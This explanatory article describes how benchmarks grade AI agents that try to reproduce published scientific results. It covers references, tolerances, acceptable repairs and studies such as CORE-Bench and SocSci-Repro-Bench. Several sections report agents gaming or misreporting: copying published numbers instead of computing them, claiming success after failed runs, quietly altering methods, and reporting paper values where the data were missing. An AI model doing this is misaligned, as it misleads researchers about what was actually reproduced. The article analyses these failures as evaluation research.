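# How benchmarks decide whether an AI agent has reproduced a scientific result

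## What does it mean for an AI agent to reproduce a published result?

A reproduction benchmark is a set of published papers and a procedure for testing whether an AI agent can obtain their results again. An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a command line, and its scaffold is the software that supplies the tools and instructions and runs the model in a loop. In a typical test, the agent receives the files of one paper, works on them for minutes or hours without human help, and submits numbers, tables or figures. A grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, then decides whether the attempt passes.

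Human researchers often fail to reproduce published results. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the 2022 round of a machine-learning reproducibility challenge in which independent researchers try to reproduce papers from leading venues. Participants completely reproduced only 18 of 28 papers that came with code and data. In six cases, they fell short even after talking to the original authors.

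### Rerunning, reimplementing and replicating

Researchers disagree about what "reproducibility" and "replicability" mean. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), an American consensus report, defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and replicability as getting consistent results across studies that each obtained their own data. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (2018) documents other researchers using the two words the other way round. The computing society ACM also did this, but swapped its definitions after 2020, according to *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024). Some agent benchmarks still use "replication" for tasks in which the agent writes new code for old data, so what the agent receives is a safer guide to the task than what the builders call it.

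In a rerun, the agent is given the paper's original data and code. It has to install the right software, find the right command and locate the result among the outputs. In a reimplementation, the agent is given the data and a description of the method, and writes the analysis itself. Both are reproduction because they use the original data. A replication tests the paper's claim on new data.

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tests reimplementation on 48 social-science papers. A language model first extracts a description of each paper's methods and blanks out the numbers in its results tables. The agent gets the description, the data and the blanked tables, and writes its own scripts to fill in the numbers. It never sees the paper, the published results or the original code.

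Two large studies of human analysts roughly show how the tasks differ in difficulty. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), analysts tried to reproduce claims from 145 papers. A claim counted as precisely reproduced if every statistic matched, and as approximately reproduced if every statistic came within 15% of the original and every p-value within 0.05. A companion study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), covers attempts to replicate claims with new data.

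| Task | Data | Code | Human success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | the authors' | the authors', adapted if necessary | 75% of papers precisely, 88% at least approximately |
| Reimplementation | the authors' | new, written from the paper | 43% precisely, 73% at least approximately |
| Reimplementation with rebuilt data | prepared again from the original source | new, written from the paper | 11% precisely, 38% at least approximately |
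| Replication | new | varies | 55% of claims again statistically significant in the original pattern |

The reproduction rates come from the accepted manuscript. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* reports that the published version has slightly higher rates for reruns, at 77% and 91%. The rows describe different papers. Authors who share their code may keep better records, and the second row rests on only about 22 papers, so the fall from 75% to 43% does not measure the effect of missing code alone. The last row uses a different criterion, so its 55% does not mean that replication is easier than rebuilding a dataset.

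### Which number counts as the right one

A grader compares the agent's output with a reference result, which may be a value, table or figure. For a rerun, the reference can be either the value printed in the paper or the value the benchmark's builders got when they ran the code themselves. Siegel and colleagues use their own runs. Kohler and colleagues use the printed values, which suits a reimplementation because the paper is the specification the agent has to meet.

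A paper's printed value and a fresh run of its code can disagree for reasons unrelated to the agent. Miske and colleagues list coding mistakes, transcription errors and faulty record keeping as causes. Suppose a paper prints a coefficient of 0.52 but its code gives 0.25. An agent that reruns the code perfectly will report 0.25, so it will pass if graded against the fresh run and fail if graded against the printed value. The agent should pass if the aim is to learn whether agents can operate research code. But if the aim is to check the paper, the benchmark needs to reveal the mismatch, which it can't do if it uses a fresh run as its reference.

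Siegel and colleagues say explicitly that they measure the first of these. Their public announcement, AI Snake Oil's *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?*, describes the activity more broadly, as setting up the code, running it and checking whether the results match the paper's, but their benchmark does not test that last step.

A reimplementation can also go wrong because the paper doesn't accurately describe what the original code did. An agent can follow the paper faithfully and still miss the published number. Kohler and colleagues used a language model to trace the causes of wrong results, and the most common cause it identified was a step that the paper left out or misdescribed. The exact share is uncertain because human auditors confirmed only 33 of 49 attributions and were unsure about ten more.

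Replicators usually check whether an effect appears again in the same direction, rather than whether the new estimate matches a reference number. A new sample gives a different estimate even when the claim is true.

Agreement with either reference does not show that the result is correct. The National Academies point out that a second researcher who reruns code with a mistake in it will get a consistent but incorrect result.

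### Why an honest rerun can give a different number

Some differences between a published result and a rerun come from rounding. If the original run gave 0.1349, the paper may report 0.13. A rerun that gives 0.1351 rounds to 0.14, so the rounded values differ by 0.01 even though the runs differ by only 0.0002. Kohler and colleagues round the agent's numbers to the same number of digits as the paper before comparing them. This removes the extra digits, but values close to a rounding boundary can still produce a mismatch.

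Other differences in results come from arithmetic. Computers store most decimal fractions approximately and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning. This format has no values between 1 and 1.0078125. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 0.0043, which is more than half of that gap, so adding 1.0 then rounds up to 1.0078125. Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first rounds back to 1.0, and the same happens when 0.0027 is added. In a 32-bit format, both orders give the same answer.

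Graphics processors divide long sums among many parallel units, and the software chooses the division partly by the type of chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that repeated runs on one device therefore usually agree, but two generations of chips may add numbers in different orders, which can change how the results are rounded. Yuan and colleagues tested language models on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Each model always chose its most probable next word, which removed deliberate randomness. For one small reasoning model, the score on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation across the 12 set-ups of about nine percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The bfloat16 scores varied because rounding differences changed which of two almost equally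 probable words the model chose, and that changed the rest of the answer. Such a score, reported from one machine, may not be exactly reproducible on another.

Many analyses also draw random numbers to split data, initialise a model or resample. A seed fixes the sequence of draws, but only for a given version of the software. The statistics language R changed how it draws random samples in version 3.6.0. With seed 1, a shuffle of the numbers from 1 to 20 begins 6, 8, 11 under the old method and 4, 7, 1 under the new one. In *Change in normal random numbers between R 3.5.3 and R 3.6.0*, a thread on a mailing list for R package developers, Martin recommends a command that restores the old behaviour. An agent that installs the current version of R and does not know about the change will run the original script correctly and still get different draws. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) warns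 that results from the machine-learning library may differ between releases, between platforms, and between CPUs and GPUs, even with identical seeds.

Even the operating system can change a result. In *Reproducibility of neuroimaging analyses across operating systems*, Glatard, Lewis and colleagues (2015) processed the same brain scans with the same programs on two versions of Linux. Removing the skull from the images gave identical results, but only 286 of 2,250 outlines of small structures deep in the brain were identical. Most of the others overlapped almost completely, though the worst pair scored 0.59 on an index where 1 means perfect overlap. The researchers traced a cause to a standard mathematical function whose output differed by a single bit between the two systems, a difference that disappeared in a short pipeline but grew in a long one.

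The National Academies treat some variation in computed results as legitimate. They say researchers can reasonably expect identical output from most computations, and should otherwise agree on an acceptable range once they understand the numerical issues. Benchmark builders have to set that range in advance for many papers. The grader then has no direct way of telling whether a 3% difference comes from a changed library or a dropped row of data.

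### The parts of a benchmark: CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench, which Siegel and colleagues at Princeton University released in September 2024, takes its papers from Code Ocean, a website where authors deposit "capsules" that bundle code, data and software settings. The team selected 90 of 5,090 capsules, with 37 from computer science, 28 from social science and 25 from medicine. A capsule had to run in under 45 minutes, start with a fairly simple command, label its outputs clearly, and give much the same results each time. The last condition excluded a capsule that returned a probability of 0.423 on one run and 0.783 on the next. The team also checked that each selected capsule ran on their own machines, so an irreproducible paper cannot explain an agent's failure. They used 45 papers for developing agents and held back the other 45 for testing.

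A task consists of one paper's files and between one and eight questions about the outputs, 181 in all. A question might ask for a model's test accuracy after a certain round of training, or for the correlation between two variables in a named plot. Each paper appears at three levels of difficulty with the same questions, which makes 270 tasks:

- At the Easy level the agent receives the complete output of a successful run and only has to find the answers in it.
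- At the Medium level it receives a Dockerfile, a recipe from which the computer builds the required software environment, with instructions for using it.
- At the Hard level it has the code, the data and a README file. It must work out which software to install and which command to run.

Each attempt runs on a fresh virtual machine, with a two-hour limit in the original tests and a $4 cap on model costs. The agent writes its answers to a file, and a separate machine collects and grades them. This setup gives every agent the same hardware and prevents it from accessing the grading code.

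The builders ran each capsule three times by hand to get the reference results. Only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary from run to run, and the grader accepts a value inside a 95% prediction interval, a range computed from the three runs that should contain the result of one further run 95% of the time. The agent passes a task only if it answers every question correctly. Each task has at least one question whose answer is impractical to guess, such as an open-ended number, so lucky guesses on the others are not enough to pass. Requiring every answer to be correct also makes tasks with more questions harder to pass. An agent that has a 90% chance of getting each question right, independently, passes 90% of one-question tasks but only 43% of eight-question tasks.

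The best agent in 2024 was CORE-Agent, which the builders had adapted from the general-purpose agent AutoGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Over three runs on the test papers, it passed 60% of tasks at the Easy level, 58% at Medium and 21% at Hard (29 of 135 attempts). Nearly all of the drop came between Medium and Hard, because at the Hard level the agent had to resolve software dependencies on its own. But it also failed two in five tasks at the Easy level, where it was given the correct outputs. There it correctly answered 88% of the text questions and 59% of those that required reading a figure. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026 several agents passed more than 97% of a corrected version of the Hard level.

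### Running and matching

Executability means that an attempt's analysis runs to completion and produces the expected output, even if the values are wrong. Accuracy means that an output agrees with the reference result under a stated rule. An agent's success rate is the share of tasks it passes. Siegel and colleagues, like many others, also call this share accuracy, which makes it easy to confuse the accuracy of one output with the agent's success rate.

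One attempt to reproduce an *Economic Journal* paper used by Kohler and colleagues was executable but not accurate. The data identify political parties by number, and the paper does not specify the number for the Democrats. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 assumed 100, but the correct number was 200. Its script produced a table of plausible estimates that earned a C, the grade for values 20% to 40% away from the published ones. Another agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, assumed 200 and earned a B. Checking only for a finished table would not have distinguished the two attempts.

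Failures of this kind are common in reruns as well. Nadgir and colleagues sorted 56 failed attempts by cause. In the largest group, 18 attempts, the agent reported the wrong metric or made the wrong computation. Another 17 attempts ran out of time, and only six failed because the agent could not install software dependencies. Fourteen of the 18 wrong answers came from a single scaffold, so the proportions depend heavily on the choice of agents.

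The grader can be wrong too. A false fail is a correct attempt that the grader marks as wrong, such as a faithful rerun that lands just outside the accepted range because it used a different processor. A false pass is an attempt that the grader marks as right although the agent did not reproduce the result. In early versions of Kohler and colleagues' system, the agents could still see the published results and often copied them into the tables. This could have led to false passes, because the copied numbers would have matched the paper exactly.

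## What has to happen before one can say the code ran?

Between receiving a paper's files and producing its results, an attempt can stop at several points. The agent may install the software but never get the script to finish, or it may get the script to finish without producing the table the task asks for. Either outcome might appear in a report as code that "ran", so a benchmark has to specify which stage it checks. The stages form a ladder:

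| Rung | What a check confirms | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies install | The software packages load | The script may crash, or may need other versions of the packages |
| The script exits without error | The computer reached the end of the script | The script may have written nothing, or skipped the part that failed |
| The expected output appears | A number, table or figure exists where it should | It may come from other data, a simpler method or an old file |
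| The output comes from the intended analysis | The data, method and settings are the paper's | It may depend on something left over on the machine |
| The same happens on a clean machine | The saved files and instructions are sufficient | The values may still disagree with the reference result |

The order is approximate. A script that reads the wrong dataset will read it again on a clean machine, so an attempt can pass the clean-machine check without running the intended analysis.

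### What each rung leaves untested

Installing old research software is often difficult. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier, 2026) cites an earlier study in which about 74% of the R scripts shared with published datasets failed to run in a clean environment. Some benchmarks focus on setup. *ResearchEnvBench* (2026) asks agents to build working environments for 44 machine-learning repositories, and *EnvAgent* (2026) does the same for 54 repositories of research and open-source software. *EnvAgent* checks for the necessary files and settings and runs short commands inside the finished container, an isolated software environment. Most of these checks don't run the whole application, so a pass means the software is ready to use, but the analysis could still crash.

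A failed installation does not always rule out a reproduction. In one CORE-Bench task, part of the paper's code needs an R package called bsts, but the requested figure does not. Nadgir and colleagues describe two scaffolds that attempted this task with the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. The open-source scaffold OpenCode tried to compile software that bsts depends on and ran out of time. Anthropic's Claude Code traced the figure to two scripts, ran only those, and passed.

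When a script stops, it returns an exit code, and by convention zero means that no error occurred. This is easy to check automatically but also easy to satisfy. In one test script, Shah and colleagues replaced a function's body with a command that halts the program. An agent could delete the lines that call the function, and the script would then finish without computing anything that depends on it. They therefore instruct the agent to write the missing function instead of commenting out the calls. A nonzero code can also be misleading, since a script can save the right result and then crash while drawing a later plot.

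The presence of the expected output is weak evidence that the agent's code produced it. The agent may have copied the answer from an existing file, a problem that a later section covers. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, points out that an agent that only wrote plausible code and one that reproduced the published number can leave identical repositories. Logs of the run could distinguish the two, but only 38% of the surveyed systems release random seeds and execution traces, while 83% release their code.

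To establish that the output comes from the intended analysis, someone has to compare the code with the paper. Kohler and colleagues, in tracing wrong results, used a language model to check step by step whether the agent's code followed the described method, contradicted it or left out part of it. The human audit showed that the model's verdicts can be wrong.

Nadgir and colleagues accept an answer even if the agent ran only the code needed to compute it, rather than the whole repository. But running only part of the code can change the result. In one of their tasks, the script sets its random seed at the top and resamples the data much later. An agent that ran only the resampling step would skip the seed and get different random draws than the full script does.

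During a long attempt, an agent also installs packages by hand, sets variables and creates files, and the final result may depend on any of these. Tools that set up software differ in how well they record such changes. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) compares tools including SetupX, which alters a running container and keeps a history of its commands, and RAT, which can write a Dockerfile that rebuilds the environment from a clean base. To compare the two, the researchers first had to replay SetupX's commands on a fresh copy of the repository.

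Running a package in a clean environment can reveal problems that its builders would never see on their own machines. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that work in companies, was tried in a clean container by a language model that had not helped to build it. The package could not be unpacked because it relied on an earlier version of the code, which was missing. Once the builders supplied that version, all 108 reference runs gave the expected scores. The model documented 11 obstacles in total, and the paper states that this was not an unaided success. PaperBench, a benchmark for rebuilding machine-learning papers, includes a rerun on a fresh machine in its grading.

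### Which repairs keep the experiment the same?

Old code often needs changes before it will run, so a benchmark of reruns can't forbid editing. Nadgir and colleagues recorded 25 sessions in which people used an agent to reproduce a published result, and counted 122 obstacles, or about five per session. Of these, 74 arose during setup, 40 while the code was running and 8 while extracting the result. Their instructions let the agent change software versions, file paths, deprecated functions and run settings, but not the "scientific logic" of any script. Shah and colleagues similarly ask for the smallest fix that works.

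A reasonable test is whether the repair would leave the results unchanged on the original author's machine. Replacing a path that begins with "C:/Users/" passes, as does swapping a function that a newer library version has removed for its current equivalent, but training on a tenth of the data fails. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that break the design of the experiments they reproduce, applies the same distinction to memory shortages. The table lists its example alongside others.

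| Obstacle | Repair that keeps the experiment | Repair that changes it | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The graphics processor runs out of memory | Process fewer examples at a time and combine their gradients before each update | Shrink the images from 256×256 to 64×64 pixels | Yu and colleagues |
| Links to the data point to a missing folder | Recreate the links | Find the paper's results on the web and submit one of them | Nadgir and colleagues |
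| A required R package will not install or load | Write a small stand-in for the one component needed to read the data | Skip the preprocessing that uses the package | Nadgir and colleagues |
| A function is missing | Write it, using the paper as a guide | Comment out the lines that use it | Shah and colleagues |

Even a legitimate repair can change the numbers. Processing fewer examples at a time can change the results of a neural network that rescales its data using each batch's average. Nadgir and colleagues found a CORE-Bench question whose answer differs between Python 3.6, which the paper used, and Python 3.12 with newer libraries. When the original software versions are still available, installing them is therefore safer than updating the code. An agent reproducing a French study of attitudes to carbon taxes repeatedly failed with current software, then switched to R 4.0.3, released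 in 2020.

Run settings are harder to classify. An agent has to be allowed to choose the dataset and the model, because one repository often contains several experiments, but it can then choose the wrong ones. In one of the 25 sessions, the agent ran the code on the wrong sample until the researcher told it to consult the paper.

Some reductions in scale are acceptable if the agent reports them. In another session, the agent estimated that training 40 models from scratch would take more than ten days, and stopped to ask what to do. It and the researcher decided to use the trained models released by the paper's authors. Testing those models could show that they achieve the published score, but not that the training procedure produces such models. If the agent had made this change without reporting it, a reader would have thought it had reproduced much more of the paper than it did.

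### Do rewrites cause failure?

Nadgir and colleagues used a language model to examine the logs of 390 attempts on the corrected version of CORE-Bench. Agents passed 95.2% of the 269 attempts in which they found the cause of a problem and applied a targeted fix, compared with 67.8% of the 59 attempts in which they abandoned the original implementation and wrote their own.

Rewriting plausibly causes some of these failures, because the new code may leave out something the old code did. In one task, agents had to report a score from a comparison of drug-sensitivity data. Two agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 could not load or compile some packages, wrote their own versions with simplified or different preprocessing, and failed. A third agent built on the same model downgraded a package, patched the paper's code for the current version of R, ran the full pipeline and passed.

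But the agents chose their own strategies, and they may have chosen to rewrite code when the obstacles were harder, since an agent that can repair code quickly has no reason to replace it. Suppose fixes and rewrites are equally effective, each succeeding on 97% of easy obstacles and 60% of hard ones. If 95% of fixes but only 21% of rewrites are for easy obstacles, fixes will succeed about 95% of the time and rewrites about 68%. The observed gap would then appear even though rewriting did no harm.

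The researchers partly address this by looking only at the 26 papers on which agents tried both strategies. The gap is almost the same, at 96% against 68%, so differences in difficulty between papers can't explain it alone. However, two agents working on the same paper can still differ in ability, in the obstacles they meet and in the time they have left. OpenAI's Codex CLI used direct fixes 82% of the time and CORE-Agent only 49%, so comparing the strategies also partly compares the scaffolds. A proper test would pause many attempts at the same obstacle and randomly assign each one to continue with a fix or a rewrite.

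### Repairing scripts with known errors

Shah and colleagues control the obstacles by inserting errors into working code. They took five social-science studies whose R code reproduced the published results and made 130 broken versions. Since every script had worked before, a correct repair was always possible. The simplest cases contain wrong paths, missing packages or typing errors. Intermediate cases add problems such as missing variables and outdated packages, and the hardest lack whole functions or blocks of code. A repair counted only if the script finished and its output matched the original output.

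In the first experiment, a language model received the broken script and the error log and had up to five tries to return a corrected script. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Coder with three prompts, for a total of 1,170 runs. Success rates ranged from 31% to 79%, depending on the model, the prompt and the type of error. Including the paper's text and supporting scripts in the prompt helped most when code was missing. For the hardest cases, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 42.9% with the shortest prompt to 71.4% with the fullest.

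In the second experiment, Qwen3-Coder worked as an agent that could inspect files, edit them and rerun the analysis for up to 20 minutes. It did much better than the same model without tools:

| Errors | Fullest prompt, no tools | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 52.9% | 81.5% | 96.3% |
| Intermediate | 55.3% | 76.9% | 91.7% |
| Hardest | 54.2% | 69.2% | 82.1% |

The model is the same in every column, so a stronger model can't explain the difference. The agents' ability to look around and try things probably explains much of it, but they also had different instructions and were not limited to five tries. The two scaffolds also differ by about 13 to 15 percentage points, so it can be misleading to attribute a reproduction score to the model alone.

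The original outputs were in the same container as the broken scripts, and only an instruction kept the agents from reading them early. Shah and colleagues inspected the logs and found that no agent had read the outputs before finishing its repair. A more important limitation is that all 130 cases come from five studies. They tell us how agents handle many combinations of errors in a few familiar scripts, but much less about how agents would handle a new paper. The published success rates also combine scripts that never ran with scripts that ran but gave the wrong output. The researchers plan to study the second group separately.

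### SocSci-Repro-Bench

Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, use code as researchers shared it, including any faults. Their SocSci-Repro-Bench has 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. Most require a number, such as a regression coefficient, or something visible in a plot, such as which measure has the largest effect. The agent gets the data, the code and a note saying which scripts to run and which to skip. It does not get the paper, and Alizadeh and colleagues removed saved results and identifying details from the files.

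The team ran each paper's code three times by hand and kept only results that matched the published ones exactly every time. They rejected one question because its three runs gave 2.32, 2.34 and 2.38. As with CORE-Bench, this screening means that irreproducible papers can't explain an agent's failures, and that the scores don't measure how often social science reproduces. Ten tasks are exempt from the screening because they lack the necessary data, and their correct answer is "No Data".

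The researchers tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex, and averaged three runs of each. A paper passes only if the agent gets all of its tasks right. "No output" means the code did not finish or did not produce what the task required.

| Measure | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Papers passed | 78.0% | 35.8% |
| Tasks with no output | 0% | 17.8% |
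| Papers with no output | 0% | 27.0% |
| Tasks passed, excluding those with no output | 93.4% | 75.5% |
| Papers passed, excluding those with no output | 78.0% | 49.2% |

Codex got stuck on problems that Claude Code solved, including missing R packages, paths to folders on the authors' own computers, and scripts that only work inside the RStudio editor. Codex also had no access to Stata, a commercial statistics program, and produced no output on 38.9% of the Stata tasks. How far the paper-level scores fall below the task-level ones depends on how errors cluster within papers, which a later section discusses.

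#### Leaving out the tasks with no output

The 75.5% figure is the share of Codex's answers that were right, so about one answer in four was wrong even after the code had run. But it isn't a fair measure of success, because it leaves out the tasks that Codex found hardest to run and keeps all of Claude Code's. An agent that gave up on 211 tasks and passed nine of the other ten would score 90%.

Keeping all 221 tasks in the denominator also shows where each agent lost points. Codex lost 17.8 percentage points to missing outputs and 20.1 to wrong answers. Claude Code lost 6.6, all to wrong answers. Missing outputs therefore account for 17.8 points of the 31.3-point gap between the agents, and wrong answers for the other 13.5. *LabCompiler* (2026), which translates laboratory protocols into instructions for machines, likewise scores the fidelity of every automated step, including those that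 fail its executability check.

#### Different prompts for the two agents

The two agents received different instructions. Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to run the existing code and to modify it only if strictly necessary. Codex passed only 47.2% of tasks with that prompt. They then gave Codex a longer prompt that listed common problems and how to solve them. They also told it to write a new script that preserves the original analysis, and to convert Stata code to R. The 62.1% comes from the longer prompt.

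The headline comparison is therefore between two combinations of model, scaffold and prompt, and Codex had more help. Its task also differed for Stata papers, because translating an analysis into another language is closer to reimplementing it than to rerunning it. Codex's result rose from 47.2% to 62.1% with a longer prompt that told it to write a new script, which is another reason not to assume that rewriting causes failure. The longer prompt changed several things at once, though, so the new script may not explain the improvement.

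The test conditions may also have contributed to Codex's difficulties. The same scaffold and model passed 97.4% of tasks on the corrected CORE-Bench, where Nadgir and colleagues gave agents full access to the web. Alizadeh and colleagues let agents install packages but blocked web searches and other downloads. The archives in their study were also less standardised than CORE-Bench's.

The researchers tested this last point by running both agents on CORE-Bench's 28 social-science papers. With the papers' titles and authors visible, both agents passed every task. After the researchers removed the identifying details, Claude Code passed 88.9% and Codex 76.5%, and the share of tasks on which Codex produced no output rose from zero to 16.7%. The researchers conclude that the details had helped agents retrieve or infer answers without reproducing the analysis. Alternatively, editing the files may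 have broken some of the code, which would also explain why more runs failed.

### When the right answer is that the code cannot run

The ten tasks with missing data test whether an agent will admit that it can't reproduce a result. One paper, for example, estimates how many people cheated on a survey in Germany and in the United States, but its archive contains only the German data. The correct answer is 0.236 for Germany and "No Data" for the United States. The agent is told in the question that it can answer "No Data".

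Alizadeh and colleagues ran the benchmark under three conditions. In the first, the agents had only the code and data. In the second, they also had the paper. In the third, they had the paper and were also prompted to try "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select whatever came closest to the published analysis.

| Condition | Claude Code, all tasks | Codex, all tasks | Claude Code, missing data | Codex, missing data |
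|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 93.4% | 62.1% | 100% | 100% |
| With the paper | 94.5% | 65.4% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| With the paper and the nudge | 94.1% | 74.1% | 70.0% | 60.0% |

Access to the paper slightly raised the overall success rates but made the agents less reliable when the data were missing. Across three runs of the ten tasks with missing data, Claude Code made 30 correct diagnoses without the paper and 19 with it. In the other 11 cases, it tended to report a number from the paper instead of saying that it could not compute one. This barely changes the overall score, because the ten tasks make up less than 5% of the benchmark.

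The effect of the nudge is less clear. Alizadeh and colleagues describe Claude Code as falling from 100% to 70%, but the nudged runs also included the paper. The right comparison is with the 63.3% it scored with the paper and no nudge, so the nudge did not make Claude Code worse. Codex did get worse, falling from 90% to 60%, or from 27 correct diagnoses to 18. This suggests that some agents respond to such pressure, but ten tasks are too few to estimate how often.

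Codex's share of tasks with no output also fell to 0.5% under the nudge. The researchers suggest the pressure encouraged it to keep working through errors. But they had kept only results that match the published values, so copying a number from the paper gives the right answer on every task that can be run. The higher score therefore can't show whether Codex ran more code or copied more numbers.

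### Runs that finish but test something else

Yu and colleagues examine attempts that run successfully but violate the experiment's design. Their system, ABE-Ralph, had an agent try to reproduce 30 well-known machine-learning methods, once each. A contract for each task lists the paper's claims, the datasets, the methods to compare, the expected results and the available computing time. After each run, the system checks the reported numbers, uses a language model to review the report against the paper's claims, and searches the code for the required components.

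The researchers report that 28 of 30 runs (93%) executed robustly. Only 13 passed all the checks without a flag. The other 17 received at least one flag, most often for incomplete execution (16 runs).

These flags range from serious to trivial. In 11 runs, at least one flag says that the agent changed the method or the experimental protocol:

- For PEGASUS, a model that summarises text, the agent could not load the pretrained version and trained one from scratch on 50,000 examples. It did worse than the models that the paper says it should beat.
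- For PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, all nine runs on simulated robots crashed. The report still claimed success at continuous control, using results from a simple game in which the only moves are left and right.
- For ColBERT, a search method, the agent left out the difficult negative examples that the model needs in order to learn which documents are irrelevant.

Five other runs were only incomplete or used the wrong names. One of them, for the language model RoBERTa, left out part of the evaluation and saved its results under an unexpected file name. In the last flagged run, a simplified version of an image-segmentation network beat the full version on a small dataset. This reverses the paper's conclusion, but it may be a real effect of having little data.

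If the flags are right, between nine and 11 of the 28 runs that executed changed the experiment, and an exit code would not have revealed this. But the flags are not fully reliable. The system assigns them partly by searching for phrases such as "from scratch" or "upper bound", which can also appear in an honest report. In one run, it flagged unstable training as a replacement of the core method, though this is a failed reproduction, not a substitution. The paper also gives two accounts of what went wrong with RAG, a method that looks up documents before answering. In one, the agent replaced the text generator with a simple lookup. In the other, the generator answered from memory when the document search failed.

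The checks can also miss problems. Yu and colleagues define the numerical check as a comparison with the published values, but the procedure in their paper only confirms that the expected datasets and methods appear in the results file. The search for required components shows that a component is in the code, but not that the experiment used it.

It is also unclear how many of the changes broke the rules. The one contract that the researchers print in full is for a "reduced-scale reproduction" on a laptop graphics card, and it permits smaller models and less training. An agent that cuts the training time under such a contract is following its instructions, so the change is a violation only if it goes beyond what the contract allows or the report conceals it.

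## How close must a reproduced number be to the published one?

An attempt can run the intended analysis and still return a number that differs slightly from the reference result. The grader therefore needs a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as a match. No single tolerance can accept every correct attempt and reject every mistake, because a mistake can change a result by less than a new random seed does. Benchmarks use different approximations, and the choice of approximation can change which of two attempts scores better.

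### A range from three runs

CORE-Bench tries to estimate the honest variation directly, with the 95% prediction interval that Siegel and colleagues base on three runs of each paper's code. The usual formula for this interval is:

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of runs, s is the standard deviation of their results, and t is a multiplier that depends on n. The 1 under the root allows for variation in the new run, and the 1/n allows for error in estimating the mean. For three runs, t is 4.303. It would be 1.96 if the builders knew the true spread of results, but they have to estimate it from three runs that may happen to lie unusually close together.

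Suppose a script trains an image classifier, and its test accuracy in three runs is 0.912, 0.915 and 0.918. The mean is 0.915 and the standard deviation is 0.003. The 95% prediction interval extends 4.303 × 0.003 × √(4/3), or about 0.015, on each side of the mean, so the grader accepts any accuracy from about 0.900 to 0.930.

This accepted range is generous, at five times the 0.006 spanned by the three runs. An agent that skipped a preprocessing step and lost a percentage point would pass with 0.905. Most of the width comes from having so few runs. Ten runs with the same standard deviation would give an interval from 0.908 to 0.922, and 0.905 would fail.

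The large multiplier limits how often the rule rejects honest reruns. If results follow a normal distribution, the rule rejects 5% of them with a multiplier of 4.303, but would reject 19% with 1.96. The 5% applies to each varying answer, so an honest rerun of a task with two independent varying answers fails almost 10% of the time.

The formula also shows why the builders had to exclude papers with very unstable results. For the rejected capsule whose two runs gave 0.423 and 0.783, the interval would run from about −3.4 to 4.6, so the grader would accept any probability.

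### When all three runs agree

For 164 of CORE-Bench's 181 questions, all three runs gave the same answer. The standard deviation is then zero, so the formula accepts only the reference value. That works for counts and for text, such as an axis label, but not for long decimals. If all three runs print 0.7342918 and an agent gets 0.7342917 because its processor adds the same numbers in a different order, the agent fails even though it has reproduced the result.

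The rule is therefore lenient when the builders saw some variation but requires an exact match when they saw none. Three runs on one machine can show the effect of random draws but not of a different processor. Rounding causes a similar problem. If the reference is 0.73 and the agent reports the unrounded 0.7342918, the answer again falls outside the zero-width interval.

Nadgir and colleagues changed both rules when they revised the benchmark, and they also dealt with other errors in its tasks. They extended each end of the interval by the default tolerance of isclose, a function in the Python library NumPy. That tolerance is 0.00001 times the reference value plus 0.00000001, or about 0.000007 for a reference of 0.7342918, so 0.7342917 passes. The revised grader also accepts an unrounded answer when the reference is rounded. In the revised benchmark, precision or rounding caused only two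 of the 56 failures that the team classified.

The new tolerance covers little more than differences in the last digits. If a newer library changes the answer from 0.7343 to 0.7351, the agent still fails. But for extremely small numbers, the fixed part of the tolerance can be too loose. If the reference is a p-value of 0.000000003, the grader will accept zero or a value four times as large as the reference.

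### Rounding and fixed percentages

A prediction interval describes how much the original code's results vary between runs. It is less informative about a reimplementation, because two correct programs may differ in ways that reruns of one program never show. Benchmark builders usually choose a simpler rule.

A benchmark can round the agent's number to the precision of the printed one and require an exact match. This test is stricter when the paper prints more digits. A printed 0.5 matches anything from 0.45 to 0.55, or 10% either way, while a printed 0.503 allows only about 0.1%.

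A fixed relative tolerance avoids this by dividing the difference by the reference value. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) uses this method in its benchmark, AutoExperiment. The benchmark removes one or more functions from the code of four machine-learning papers, and the agent must rewrite them. The agent has the rest of the code, the commands that run the experiments, and the paper without its numerical results. It passes only if every experiment that depends on the missing functions gives a result within 5% of a fresh run of the original code. With one function missing, an average of about six experiments must meet this limit.

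The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 36.5% of tasks with one function missing and 9.6% with two missing. Most of this drop, which Kim and colleagues call precipitous, is expected because the model has to write two functions correctly instead of one. If it had an independent 36.5% chance of writing each function correctly, it would pass about 13% of tasks with two missing.

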